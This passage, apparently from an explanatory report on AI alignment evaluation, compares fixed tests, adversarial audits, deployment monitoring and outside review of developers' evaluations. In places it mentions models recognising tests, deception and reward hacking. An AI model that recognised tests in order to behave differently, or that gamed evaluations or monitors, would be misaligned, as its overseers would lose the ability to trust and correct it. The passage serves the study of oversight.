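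That reasoning applies to choosing candidates for further tests, where a false alarm uses up 5 units. A false verdict on a whole model does far more harm, because developers will stop acting on warnings from auditors who often accuse benign models. The final verdict therefore needs a stricter threshold.

### How laboratories combine fixed tests and adversarial audits

Developers now use several methods together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which auditors try to make a model misbehave. The company also simulates deployment. Anthropic combines adversarial audits with human reading of transcripts, tools that read activations, and monitoring of its models in use.

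Fixed tests are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing successive models. But they cover only the risks someone thought of in advance, just as candidate-gene studies covered only genes chosen in advance, and a new model may recognise the tests. Adversarial audits can find behaviours that nobody listed, although their scores depend on the auditor's skill and information. A sensible approach is to use audits to find new problems, then turn each confirmed problem into a fixed test for later models.

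Monitoring real use is the most practical way to look for very rare behaviours. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, far more than the 2,100 transcripts of a light audit. Monitoring real use also avoids artificial scenarios that a model may identify as possible tests. But the model may already have caused harm by the time a monitor detects something.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat audits before deployment, monitoring during deployment and investigation of incidents afterwards as separate parts of oversight, and warn that all three may become harder. Their report draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government and elsewhere.

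Someone also has to check whether a developer's tests measure what they should. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, announced in November 2026, in which staff from Transluce, an outside evaluator, work at OpenAI and review its internal alignment evaluations. They plan to examine how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and to share their conclusions with the company and the public.
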